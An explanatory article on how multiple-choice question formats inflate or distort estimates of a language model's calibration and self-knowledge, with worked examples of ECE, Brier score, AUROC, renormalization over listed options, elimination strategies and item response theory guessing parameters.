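# How multiple-choice formats distort estimates of a language model's uncertainty and self-knowledge

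## What is being measured when a model's confidence is tested with multiple-choice questions?

A large language model writes text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token, and choosing among them. It almost always answers factual questions fluently, but readers can't tell from the fluency whether an answer is right. Researchers therefore try to give each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, which should be high for right answers and low for wrong ones, and then check whether these numbers are reliable.

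Many tests of a language model's confidence use multiple-choice questions. The model picks an answer from a short list, and researchers compare its confidence with how often it is right. If answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, that isn't enough to conclude that the model "knows what it knows", because the model was choosing from a list that contained the right answer.

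### One question in two formats

Psychologists studying human confidence had to deal with this difference decades before language models existed. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of that research, used a single question to set out the possible formats. In its open form the question is "What is absinthe?" The respondent supplies an answer and then gives the probability that it is correct. With three options, the question becomes:

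Absinthe is
- (a) a precious stone
- (b) a liqueur
- (c) a Caribbean island

The option marked as correct, here (b), is the *key*. The wrong options, (a) and (c), are *distractors*. An *open-ended answer* is one the model writes without seeing any options.

The format also changes which confidence levels make sense. Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed out that the open form allows the whole range from 0 to 1. A respondent who picks the most likely of *k* options should never report less than 1/*k*, which is 33% in this example. Someone who has never heard of absinthe could reasonably report 2% confidence in an open-ended guess and 33% in a choice from the list, even though their knowledge of absinthe is the same in both cases.

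### Where a model's confidence comes from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 27 methods of estimating confidence into three families. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the text of its answer, which on a multiple-choice question can be a single letter such as "B". Verbalized confidence is the probability the model states, in words or numbers, when asked how sure it is. Agreement among samples is the degree to which the model's answers match when it answers the same question several times. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies comparing these sources reach different conclusions about which is best. The measures below apply to any of them, provided the result is a number between 0 and 1.

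### Ten answers, scored three ways

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single wrong answer at 0.8 doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, since one in five such answers should be wrong.

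The table below gives ten hypothetical answers, five right and five wrong. The last column shows the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
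| 6 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.3 | wrong | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.3 | wrong | 0.09 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping the answers by confidence, with each group weighted by its size. Zero is perfect. In the table the answers fall into three groups:

- at 0.9, three of four answers are right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15;
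- at 0.6, two of four are right, so the gap is 0.10;
- at 0.3, neither of two is right, so the gap is 0.30.

ECE = (4/10 × 0.15) + (4/10 × 0.10) + (2/10 × 0.30) = 0.16

A real test would need many more answers in each group than this example has. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Every group in this example is overconfident, and the average confidence of 0.66 exceeds the accuracy of 0.50, but an equally underconfident set of answers could have the same ECE. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy.

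The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The last column of the table adds up to 2.06, so the Brier score is 2.06 / 10 = 0.206. The measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. His version adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so it is twice the score that researchers now report for right and wrong answers.

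*AUROC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. This interpretation became familiar through medicine, where *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explained AUROC as the probability that a doctor rates a diseased patient with more suspicion than a healthy one. For the ten answers, pairing each of the five right ones with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two are equal in seven, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in two. Counting ties as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies, gives AUROC = (16 + 3.5) /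 25 = 0.78.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the model halved every confidence in the table, its AUROC would still be 0.78, but its ECE and Brier score would change. AUROC is therefore useful for signals that rank answers sensibly but are on the wrong scale, which is why *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relied on it for verbalized confidence and sample agreement.

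### Why good calibration is not self-knowledge

*Self-knowledge* here means a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. Calibration does not guarantee it. Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers, five right and five wrong, and reports a confidence of 0.5 on all of them. Half of its answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user decide which answers to check. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warned about ECE for this reason in *CALIBER*, a paper on training models to report confidence.

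A model's confidence can also be poorly calibrated but still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) describes a model whose confidence is always 0.9 on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones. These numbers are badly off as probabilities, because answers at 0.8 are never right, but anyone who learned the pattern could use them to identify every wrong answer. Here are the three cases on the same ten answers.

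| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.16 | 0.206 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 on every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1 |

ECE favors the uninformative model, AUROC favors the one with the wrong scale, and the Brier score prefers the first table to either. The Brier score behaves this way because it mixes the two qualities. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, reviewed several ways of taking it apart, among them one by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that splits it into three terms:

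Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is accuracy times one minus accuracy, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.031 for the first table. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each confidence group is from the overall accuracy, and is 0.075 here. Together the terms give 0.25 + 0.031 − 0.075 = 0.206, as before. For the model that always reports 0.5, the calibration and resolution terms are both zero, because its confidence matches its overall accuracy and doesn't vary between questions.

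Yates reported that meteorologists called someone who always announces the long-run frequency a "no skill" forecaster, but thought the label a little unfair because getting that frequency right takes some knowledge. A language model likewise needs some self-knowledge to estimate its own average accuracy correctly, but that average is a very small part of self-knowledge. Yates already suspected in 1982 that research was concentrating on calibration at the expense of more important qualities.

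The problem also appears in real results. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaMA3 on exam questions in 15 languages. In Yoruba, the model got 27.4% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, with an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.58. In Spanish, it got 52.0% right, with an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.72. Judged by ECE alone, the model's confidence is more than twice as good in Yoruba, even though it can hardly answer the questions in that language or tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

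### The letter-option result of 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, did the most to attach the phrase "know what they know" to language models. It studied four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These were pretrained models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained further to act as chat assistants. The questions included all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many contributors, and MMLU, a set of exam-style questions across academic subjects.

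Each prompt contained a question, a list of options labeled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the word "Answer:". The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each label. For their calibration charts, they pooled the probabilities for all options, sorted them into ten groups of equal size, and compared the average probability in each group with the share of its options that were correct. For ECE, they used only the model's top choice on each question, which they noted gives a larger error than using every option.

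The largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and with a few worked examples in the prompt. It also held up on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on LogiQA, a logic test that was difficult for the models. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks, so easy questions alone don't explain the good calibration.

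"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" states that, for its calibration result, it was "crucial that the model gets to see the answer choices explicitly" before choosing. The researchers would not have expected calibrated probabilities without the list, because an open-ended answer can be phrased in many ways. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct answers to the same question, so a model that is certain of the fact must still divide its probability between these and many other wordings. A low probability on one wording may reflect doubt about the fact or just a choice of words. Lettered options remove this ambiguity because each answer has one short label. Calibration was poorer in BIG-Bench's default format, where the model sees the choices but must write out the text of the one it picks.

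Kadavath and colleagues did not treat this as proof of self-knowledge. They listed calibration and self-knowledge as separate parts of honesty and hoped to use calibration to build towards self-knowledge. Much of their paper tests models on answers the models wrote themselves. They also recognized that the letter task is easier than it looks, because the model only has to weigh a few concrete options against each other, without judging whether any of them is true on its own. When they replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse.

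The result does not carry over unchanged to the models people use, which have had further training. Kadavath and colleagues found that one of their own models looked badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, although flattening all its probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this. Plaut and colleagues then tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. Most were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others. Their probabilities still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and average AUROC rose strongly with accuracy, from 0.52 for the least accurate model to 0.86 for the most accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats the harm that post-training does to calibration as familiar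 background.

The confidence that models state also exceeds their accuracy on average. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six question sets, most of them multiple choice or true/false. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easier sets, so whether a model appeared overconfident depended partly on the questions used.

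### Why the format became standard

Researchers kept using multiple choice despite these complications because it simplifies two otherwise difficult steps, grading answers and defining confidence. Plaut and colleagues chose it because each question has exactly one correct answer, so they did not have to deal with partially correct answers or alternative phrasings. Zhou and colleagues explained that researchers grading open-ended answers have to approximate correctness with text-overlap scores or another language model as judge, and that these methods often disagree, sometimes enough to reverse a study's conclusion. Confidence in a multiple-choice answer is the probability the model assigns to the chosen option, but confidence in free text has no agreed definition, and the estimate depends on the method.

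Researchers have good reason to prefer multiple-choice questions because they are convenient to score, but most questions that people ask a model come without options. Open-ended answers can be worded in many ways, which makes them hard to score and also led Kadavath and colleagues to expect poor calibration without a list of options. Their example question asked who the first president of the United States was and offered Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson. A model could assign 95% probability to Washington because it knows the answer, or because it can rule out a singer and a twenty-first-century president. Its confidence may be perfectly calibrated in either case, so the calibration may depend on the list as well as the model.

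## How does seeing a list of options change a model's confidence?

Adding a list of options to a question reveals that the right answer is on the list. A model that uses this fact should become more confident in every listed option, because it can rule out all the unlisted answers. How much its confidence rises depends on which wrong options the test writer chose.

### One state of knowledge, three confidence levels

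Suppose a model sees a question without options. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and three wrong answers 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. All other answers share the remaining 0.40.

The model then sees the same question with those four answers as options. Together they hold 0.60 of its probability. The model should renormalize by setting the unlisted answers to zero and dividing the other four probabilities by 0.60, so that they add up to 1. The right answer now has a probability of 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50.

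Now suppose the test writer replaces the wrong option that had a probability of 0.20 with one that the model gives only 0.02. The probabilities of the four options then sum to 0.42, so the right answer's share rises to 0.30 / 0.42 = 0.71.

| Answer | No options | Strong rival listed | Weak rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Strong rival | 0.20 | 0.33 | – |
| Weak rival | 0.02 | – | 0.05 |
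| Two other wrong answers, each | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Everything else | 0.38 | – | – |

The model's knowledge is the same in the first and last columns, yet all three confidences can be well calibrated. Suppose a model has these probabilities on 1,000 questions and they are accurate, so its favorite answer is right on 300. The correct answer is among the four options that include the strong rival on 600 of the questions. Only those 600 can appear on a test with that list, since a valid question has to include its correct answer. The favorite is right on 300 of the 600, or 50%. With the weak rival on the list instead, 420 questions qualify, and the favorite is right on 300 of them, or 71%. A model that reported confidences of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.71 on the three tests would have an ECE of zero on each.

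### What the calculation assumes about the test writer

Dividing by 0.60 is correct only if the list carries no information beyond "the answer is one of these four". Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

P(*i* is right, given the list) = *p*ᵢ × P(list if *i* is right) / sum over all listed *j* of [*p*ⱼ × P(list if *j* is right)]

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for answer *i* without options, and P(list if *i* is right) is the chance that the test writer would write this exact list if *i* were the correct answer. If that chance is the same for every listed option, it cancels, leaving only the simple division. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern discuss it in *Updating Probabilities*.

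A test writer who draws distractors at random from all the wrong answers satisfies the condition, because every set of distractors is then equally likely whichever answer is the key. But most writers start from the key and look for wrong answers that will tempt people. Suppose a model is unsure of Australia's capital and gives Sydney 0.60 and Canberra 0.30. If a question offers only these two cities, renormalizing gives Sydney 0.67 and Canberra 0.33. However, Sydney is the obvious distractor when the key is Canberra, while a writer whose key was Sydney could just as well use Melbourne. Suppose the writer would offer this pair 80% of the time if the key were Canberra, but only 30% of the time if it were Sydney. Multiplying the model's original probabilities by these rates gives 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 for Canberra and 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 for Sydney, so Canberra's probability becomes 0.24 / 0.42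 = 0.57.

The Monty Hall puzzle, one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, involves the same mistake. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors and reveals a goat. Switching to the other closed door wins two times out of three, even though the choice looks like a two-option question with even odds. The host could have opened either of the other doors if the contestant's door hides the car, but he had no choice if the other closed door hides it. His action is therefore evidence about where the car is, just as a writer's choice of distractors is evidence about the correct answer.

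Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed only when the possible lists never overlap, so each answer belongs to exactly one list. This is true of a question that always offers the same seven continents, but not of an ordinary exam question, where the writer could have combined the key with many different distractors. Renormalization may still be right for an exam question, depending on how the writer chose the options. A model with perfect open-ended probabilities could renormalize them exactly and still be miscalibrated on a test full of clever distractors. Another model could do better on that test by learning test writers' habits, which can be enough to identify the key without seeing the question.

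### Do models renormalize?

Renormalization leaves the ratio between any two listed options unchanged. In the example above, the ratio of the right answer to its strong rival stays at 3 to 2 when the list appears. Adding or removing a third option shouldn't change that ratio either. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and researchers can test it without knowing a model's open-ended probabilities.

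Removing one answer option should not change the ratio between a model's probabilities for two others, but it often does. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which put World Values Survey questions to language models, illustrates this with the question "How important is family in your life?" With all options present, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important", a ratio of 12 to 1. Without the option "not at all important", which had attracted very little probability, the figures might become 75% and 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1.

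Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran a much larger test with almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that sorts texts into categories. For each text, they took the correct label and the strongest wrong label, then added a third. Every kind of added label shifted the odds between the original two by more than random variation could explain, even an off-topic label that received at most 0.1% of the probability. The typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 in log-odds. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 0.70 down to about 0.63 or up to about 0.76.

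Jev doesn't generate text, but Rajput and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that reads all the options in its prompt. Adding one option shifted its log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10. A shift of 1 would change a probability of 0.70 to either 0.46 or 0.86. The log-odds of a model that scores each option separately and then divides by the total hardly changed, as expected mathematically. The researchers measured these shifts only on texts where both labels were serious candidates, about a quarter of the total, so the results don't describe easy questions. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the experiment on an open text-classification model, with and without extra training, and independence failed in both versions.

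Some departures from simple division are reasonable. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the right label's average probability in Jev barely changed, from 0.656 to 0.640. Treating the paraphrase as a separate competitor would have cut it to about 0.49. Jev's behavior makes more sense here, since rewording a wrong answer doesn't make it more likely to be true. A change in confidence caused by an off-topic label that nobody would choose is harder to justify, because the label provides no evidence about which of the two serious candidates is right.

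Researchers can also renormalize the probabilities themselves. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) had language models score complete statements, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and the same sentence with "Iran", then converted the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over the candidates. The models never saw a list. Most were overconfident, and calibration improved as the number of candidates grew. If the underlying probabilities had been accurate and the candidate sets neutral, calibration would have been equally good at any length. This suggests that a short list can make a model look overconfident partly because the calculation leaves out most of the competing answers.

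### Ruling out options without knowing the answer

Elimination uses the same arithmetic. On the three-option absinthe question, someone who has never heard the word starts with 1/3 on each option. If they know the names of the Caribbean islands, they can set "a Caribbean island" to zero, which raises the other two to 1/2. If they also know their gemstones, they can rule out the gemstone option, which raises "a liqueur" to 1. They are now certain and correct, although they knew nothing about absinthe before they read the options.

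The same knowledge barely helps in the open-ended version. If each of the three descriptions starts at a probability of 0.02 among many other possibilities, ruling out the stone and the island raises "a liqueur" only to 0.02 / 0.96, or about 0.021. Elimination helps much more on a multiple-choice test because it leaves so few candidates.

Ruling out options requires reliable judgments about wrong answers, and early chat models were poor at these. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, gave GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models questions with two options and asked them to name either the correct one or the incorrect one, so either answer implied the other. Every model was less accurate at naming the incorrect option, and the smallest often did worse than chance. GPT-3.5's answers to the two versions agreed on only 72% to 87% of questions, while asking again for the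 correct option gave the same answer at least 95% of the time. When LLaMA-2 models worked through longer lists by removing one option at a time, accuracy fell with each removal.

Some of these failures came from the instruction, since many faulty explanations argued that an option was right when the task was to show that it was wrong. The gap also narrowed in larger models. A program can avoid the problem by eliminating options for the model. Ma and Du (2023), in *PoE*, had a model score every option, masked those that seemed wrong, and then had it choose among the rest. The method helped most on logical reasoning tasks.

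More recent models eliminate options without being told to. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the reasoning that models wrote before answering and found that elimination was one of their strategies, even when the question was hidden. In one case, a model discarded options because spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice. Written reasoning is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer, although these explanations passed several consistency checks.

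### Choosing the least wrong option

A model can also pick the right option just by finding it more plausible than the others, even if it might accept several of those others when shown each one alone. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested this idea on seven models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA 3 70B, with questions from MMLU and the medical set MedMCQA. For several experiments, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in every ordering of the options, where it seemed to know the answer securely.

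Each option was first turned into a separate yes/no question. On MMLU, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the correct options but rejected only 73% of the incorrect ones. LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97% of the correct options and rejected just 42% of the incorrect ones. The same models had never chosen these incorrect options in the multiple-choice version.

Four further experiments looked for the cause:

- **Option probabilities.** In four open models, the average probability of "yes" for the most convincing wrong option was 84% to 99% of that for the correct one. This comparison overstates how close the options were, because it includes wrong options only when the model had accepted them.
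- **No correct option.** The researchers replaced the key with meaningless text and allowed the reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply about 60% of the time and GPT-4o mini about 33%. Otherwise they usually still picked one of the wrong options.
- **Multiple selections.** On questions that the models had got wrong, the researchers asked for every option that seemed correct. When a model selected several, the key was among them 79% to 94% of the time. Selecting three of four options at random would include the key 75% of the time, so the lower figures are weak evidence of hidden knowledge.
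- **Replaced distractors.** The researchers took the wrong option that a model had chosen and replaced it with meaningless text. The models then found the key in 31% to 58% of cases. Guessing among the three meaningful options would succeed 33% of the time, so the key was often the model's next choice, but not always.

The experiment without a correct option is the most persuasive, because the models were allowed to reject the whole list and often didn't. Another possible explanation for the yes/no results is that merely mentioning an answer makes a model more inclined to accept it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. In their example, a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence each to the claims that he was born in 1980 and that he was born in 1990.

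They tested the idea on 1,000 trivia questions by having the model Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each question separately. Its confidences often added up to more than 1, and the total was higher on average for questions it had answered wrongly. Dividing each confidence by the total, which is again renormalization, would reduce the two birth years to 50% each. The researchers combined this correction with a measure of agreement among repeated answers. On the trivia set, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 compared with the best alternative.

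A model that says "yes" to three of four options when asked about each separately can still put a high probability on one letter when it sees them together, because the letters' probabilities must sum to 1. Choosing the least wrong option is also the correct strategy when the instructions promise that exactly one is right. The model's confidence in a letter therefore reflects how that option compares with the others on the list.

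### When the options make a difference

Options could help a model while it is working on a question or only when it picks its final answer. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) compared 27 models on 15 question sets and varied whether the options appeared before or after the reasoning. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could reason with the options in view than when they answered without options. Working out an answer and then picking the closest option accounted for only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them. In the remaining cases, the models used the list in some other way, such as testing the options against the question.

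Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, separated these effects more finely with questions about videos. They used AI agents that search a video step by step, choosing clips and inspecting frames before answering. Saving every step of the search let them rerun an agent from any point and show it the options only then. The table gives the percentage correct on six question sets for Gaia, one of their three agents.

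| Question set | Options from the start | Open-ended | Open-ended, matched to options | Options at the last step | Options halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5 | 55.5 | 78.4 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| EgoSchema | 81.0 | 18.2 | 72.8 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| LVBench | 82.3 | 58.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| QBench-Video | 68.3 | 51.6 | 60.8 | 65.6 | 68.1 |
| Perception Test | 80.6 | 64.1 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
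| Video-MME v2 | 67.8 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

The gap between the first two columns of scores has several causes, including how strictly the open-ended answers were graded. Another language model rated each of these answers out of 100, and a rating of at least 80 counted as correct. Moving that threshold changed the average gap across the study from 13 to 42 points.

Matching removes most of this problem. The agent answers without seeing the options, and a separate model that hasn't seen the video picks the option closest to that answer. On EgoSchema this raises the score from 18.2% to 72.8%, so grading caused most of the apparent drop. The list can still raise the score, because a vague answer can count as correct if the other options are even further from it.

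Showing the options only at the last step leaves the agent's search and evidence unchanged, but lets the agent choose an option instead of the matcher. The difference between the last-step and matching scores therefore measures what the agent gains by comparing the options with its evidence when it answers. The last-step score was higher in 17 of 18 combinations of agent and question set. Part of the difference comes from lucky guesses, because the agent had to choose an option and the matcher could decline. On LVBench, the matcher declined for 10% of Gaia's answers, and random guesses on those would have recovered about 2.5 of the 11.4 points between the two scores.

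The difference between the score with options shown only at the last step and the score with options shown from the start indicates how much the list also helped the agent search. It never exceeded 3.4 points in favor of the full multiple-choice format. When the options appeared halfway through, agents searched for clips more often and inspected single frames less often, but the effect on accuracy was small and varied between agents. Piercy and colleagues concluded that most of the advantage of multiple choice arises when the agent answers. The agent could still reason about the options at that point, so the result doesn't show whether it compared them carefully or simply selected a label.

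The study measured accuracy, not confidence, but a calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. On LVBench, Gaia ended its search with the same evidence whether or not it then saw the options. To be calibrated, it would have needed an average confidence of about 59% in its free answers, as graded by that judge, and 79% in the options it chose immediately afterwards.

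## What do the guessing and discrimination parameters of item response theory show?

*Item response theory* (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict a response from the test taker's ability and the properties of the question. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and researchers now apply it to language models by treating each one as a test taker. Its guessing parameter describes how often a test taker who doesn't know the answer still gets the question right, which is what the list of options adds to a multiple-choice score.

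### From one parameter to three

Every version below uses the logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 0 for large negative numbers and 1 for large positive ones.

The one-parameter model (1PL), also called the Rasch model, is

P = σ(θ − *b*)

P is the chance of a right answer, θ (theta) is the test taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a test taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The scale has no natural zero, and researchers usually set the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

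The two-parameter model (2PL) adds the *discrimination parameter*, *a*, which sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability:

P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

On a question of difficulty 0, test takers with abilities of −1 and 1 have an 18% and an 82% chance of answering correctly if *a* is 1.5. If *a* is 0.5, their chances are 38% and 62%, so their answers are much weaker evidence of who is abler. A negative *a* means that abler test takers do worse, which is often a sign that the answer key is wrong.

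Discrimination in this sense compares many test takers on one question, while AUROC compares one test taker's confidence across many questions. A benchmark can therefore consist entirely of highly discriminating questions without measuring self-knowledge.

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds the *guessing parameter*, *c*, the chance that a test taker of very low ability still answers correctly:

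P = *c* + (1 − *c*)σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

One way to read the formula is that the test taker knows the answer with probability σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) and otherwise guesses, with a chance *c* of being right. The total probability of a right answer is then σ + (1 − σ)*c*, which rearranges to the formula. Setting *c* to 0 gives the 2PL, and also setting *a* to 1 gives the 1PL.

Researchers typically expect *c* to be close to one divided by the number of options, as *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) notes. In the 3PL, *c* is assumed to be the same for everyone who attempts a question. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) reports that this assumption is disputed. An obvious reason to doubt it is that test takers who can rule out some options guess better than those who can't.

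### What the floor does to scores

The table compares an open-ended question with a four-option one. Both have *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, but *c* is 0 for the open-ended question and 0.25 for the four-option one. The last two columns show Fisher information, which measures how much one answer narrows down the estimate of the test taker's ability.

| Ability θ | Chance of success, *c* = 0 | Chance of success, *c* = 0.25 | Information, *c* = 0 | Information, *c* = 0.25 |
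|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The options raise the weak test taker's chance of a correct answer by 24 percentage points and the strong one's by one point. Weak models gain the most because they guess on the most questions. The guessing floor also shrinks every difference between two test takers by a quarter, so the gap between the first two rows falls from 45 points to 34.

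The information columns come from a formula that Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give for the 3PL:

I = *a*²(P − *c*)²(1 − P) / [(1 − *c*)²P]

With *c* = 0 this reduces to *a*²P(1 − P). When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5 and the information is 0.25*a*². With *c* = 0.25, P rises to 0.625 and the information falls to 0.15*a*², because a right answer is weaker evidence of ability when it could be a lucky guess. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so a tester would need about 1.7 times as many four-option questions to measure this test taker as precisely, and about eight times as many for the test taker at −2.

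### Correcting a score for lucky guesses

The know-or-guess reading also gives a simple correction for a whole test. Suppose a language model knows 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60 at random. It gets about 15 of the guesses right and scores 55%. To recover the 40%, subtract the chance rate and rescale:

Share known = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*) = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40

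Here *k* is the number of options. Subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer gives the same result, 55 − 45/3 = 40, so examiners have also used the correction as a penalty.

The correction depends on the assumption that the model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. If the model still knew 40 answers outright but could rule out two wrong options on each of the other 60 questions, it would score 70%, and its corrected score would be 60%. If distractors misled it on all 60, it would score 40%, and its corrected score would be only 20%.

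### Two models with the same score and different self-knowledge

Suppose two versions of this model both know the answers to 40 questions and guess on the other 60. Version one can't tell which of its answers are guesses and reports a confidence of 0.55 every time. Version two reports 1.0 when it knows the answer and 0.25 when it guesses. The lower half of the table covers the case where both versions answer the same questions without options, report the same confidences and never guess correctly.

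| Test | Measure | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | ECE | 0 | 0 |
| | Brier score | 0.2475 | 0.1125 |
| | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Open-ended | ECE | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| | Brier score | 0.2625 | 0.0375 |
| | AUROC | 0.50 | 1 |

Both versions are perfectly calibrated on the multiple-choice test, but only the second has any self-knowledge about individual questions. The Brier score separates them. On the open-ended test, accuracy drops to 40% and version one is overconfident by 0.15. Version two is overconfident by the same average amount because it still gives its guesses 0.25, so ECE is again the same for both. But version two can tell its guesses from its other answers. If it lowered its confidence in the guesses to zero, its confidence would match the outcome on every question, whereas the best version one could do is report 0.40 for everything.

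Real models sometimes come close to version one. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six models attribute texts to authors of different ages, DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5.2. Three other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Stated confidence predicted which model had answered much better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

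Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Constant confidence also produces this pattern, because accuracy varies with difficulty. In their tests, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, gave more nuanced estimates.

### Why lucky guesses limit AUROC

Version two has perfect self-knowledge, yet its AUROC on the multiple-choice test is only 0.86. Of its 55 right answers, 15 are lucky guesses with a confidence of 0.25, the same as its wrong answers. No method of estimating confidence could separate these lucky guesses from the wrong answers, because the model has no information that distinguishes them. Each comparison between a lucky guess and a wrong answer is a tie, which AUROC counts as half, so the highest possible AUROC is one minus half the lucky share of right answers, or 1 − (15/55)/2 = 0.86.

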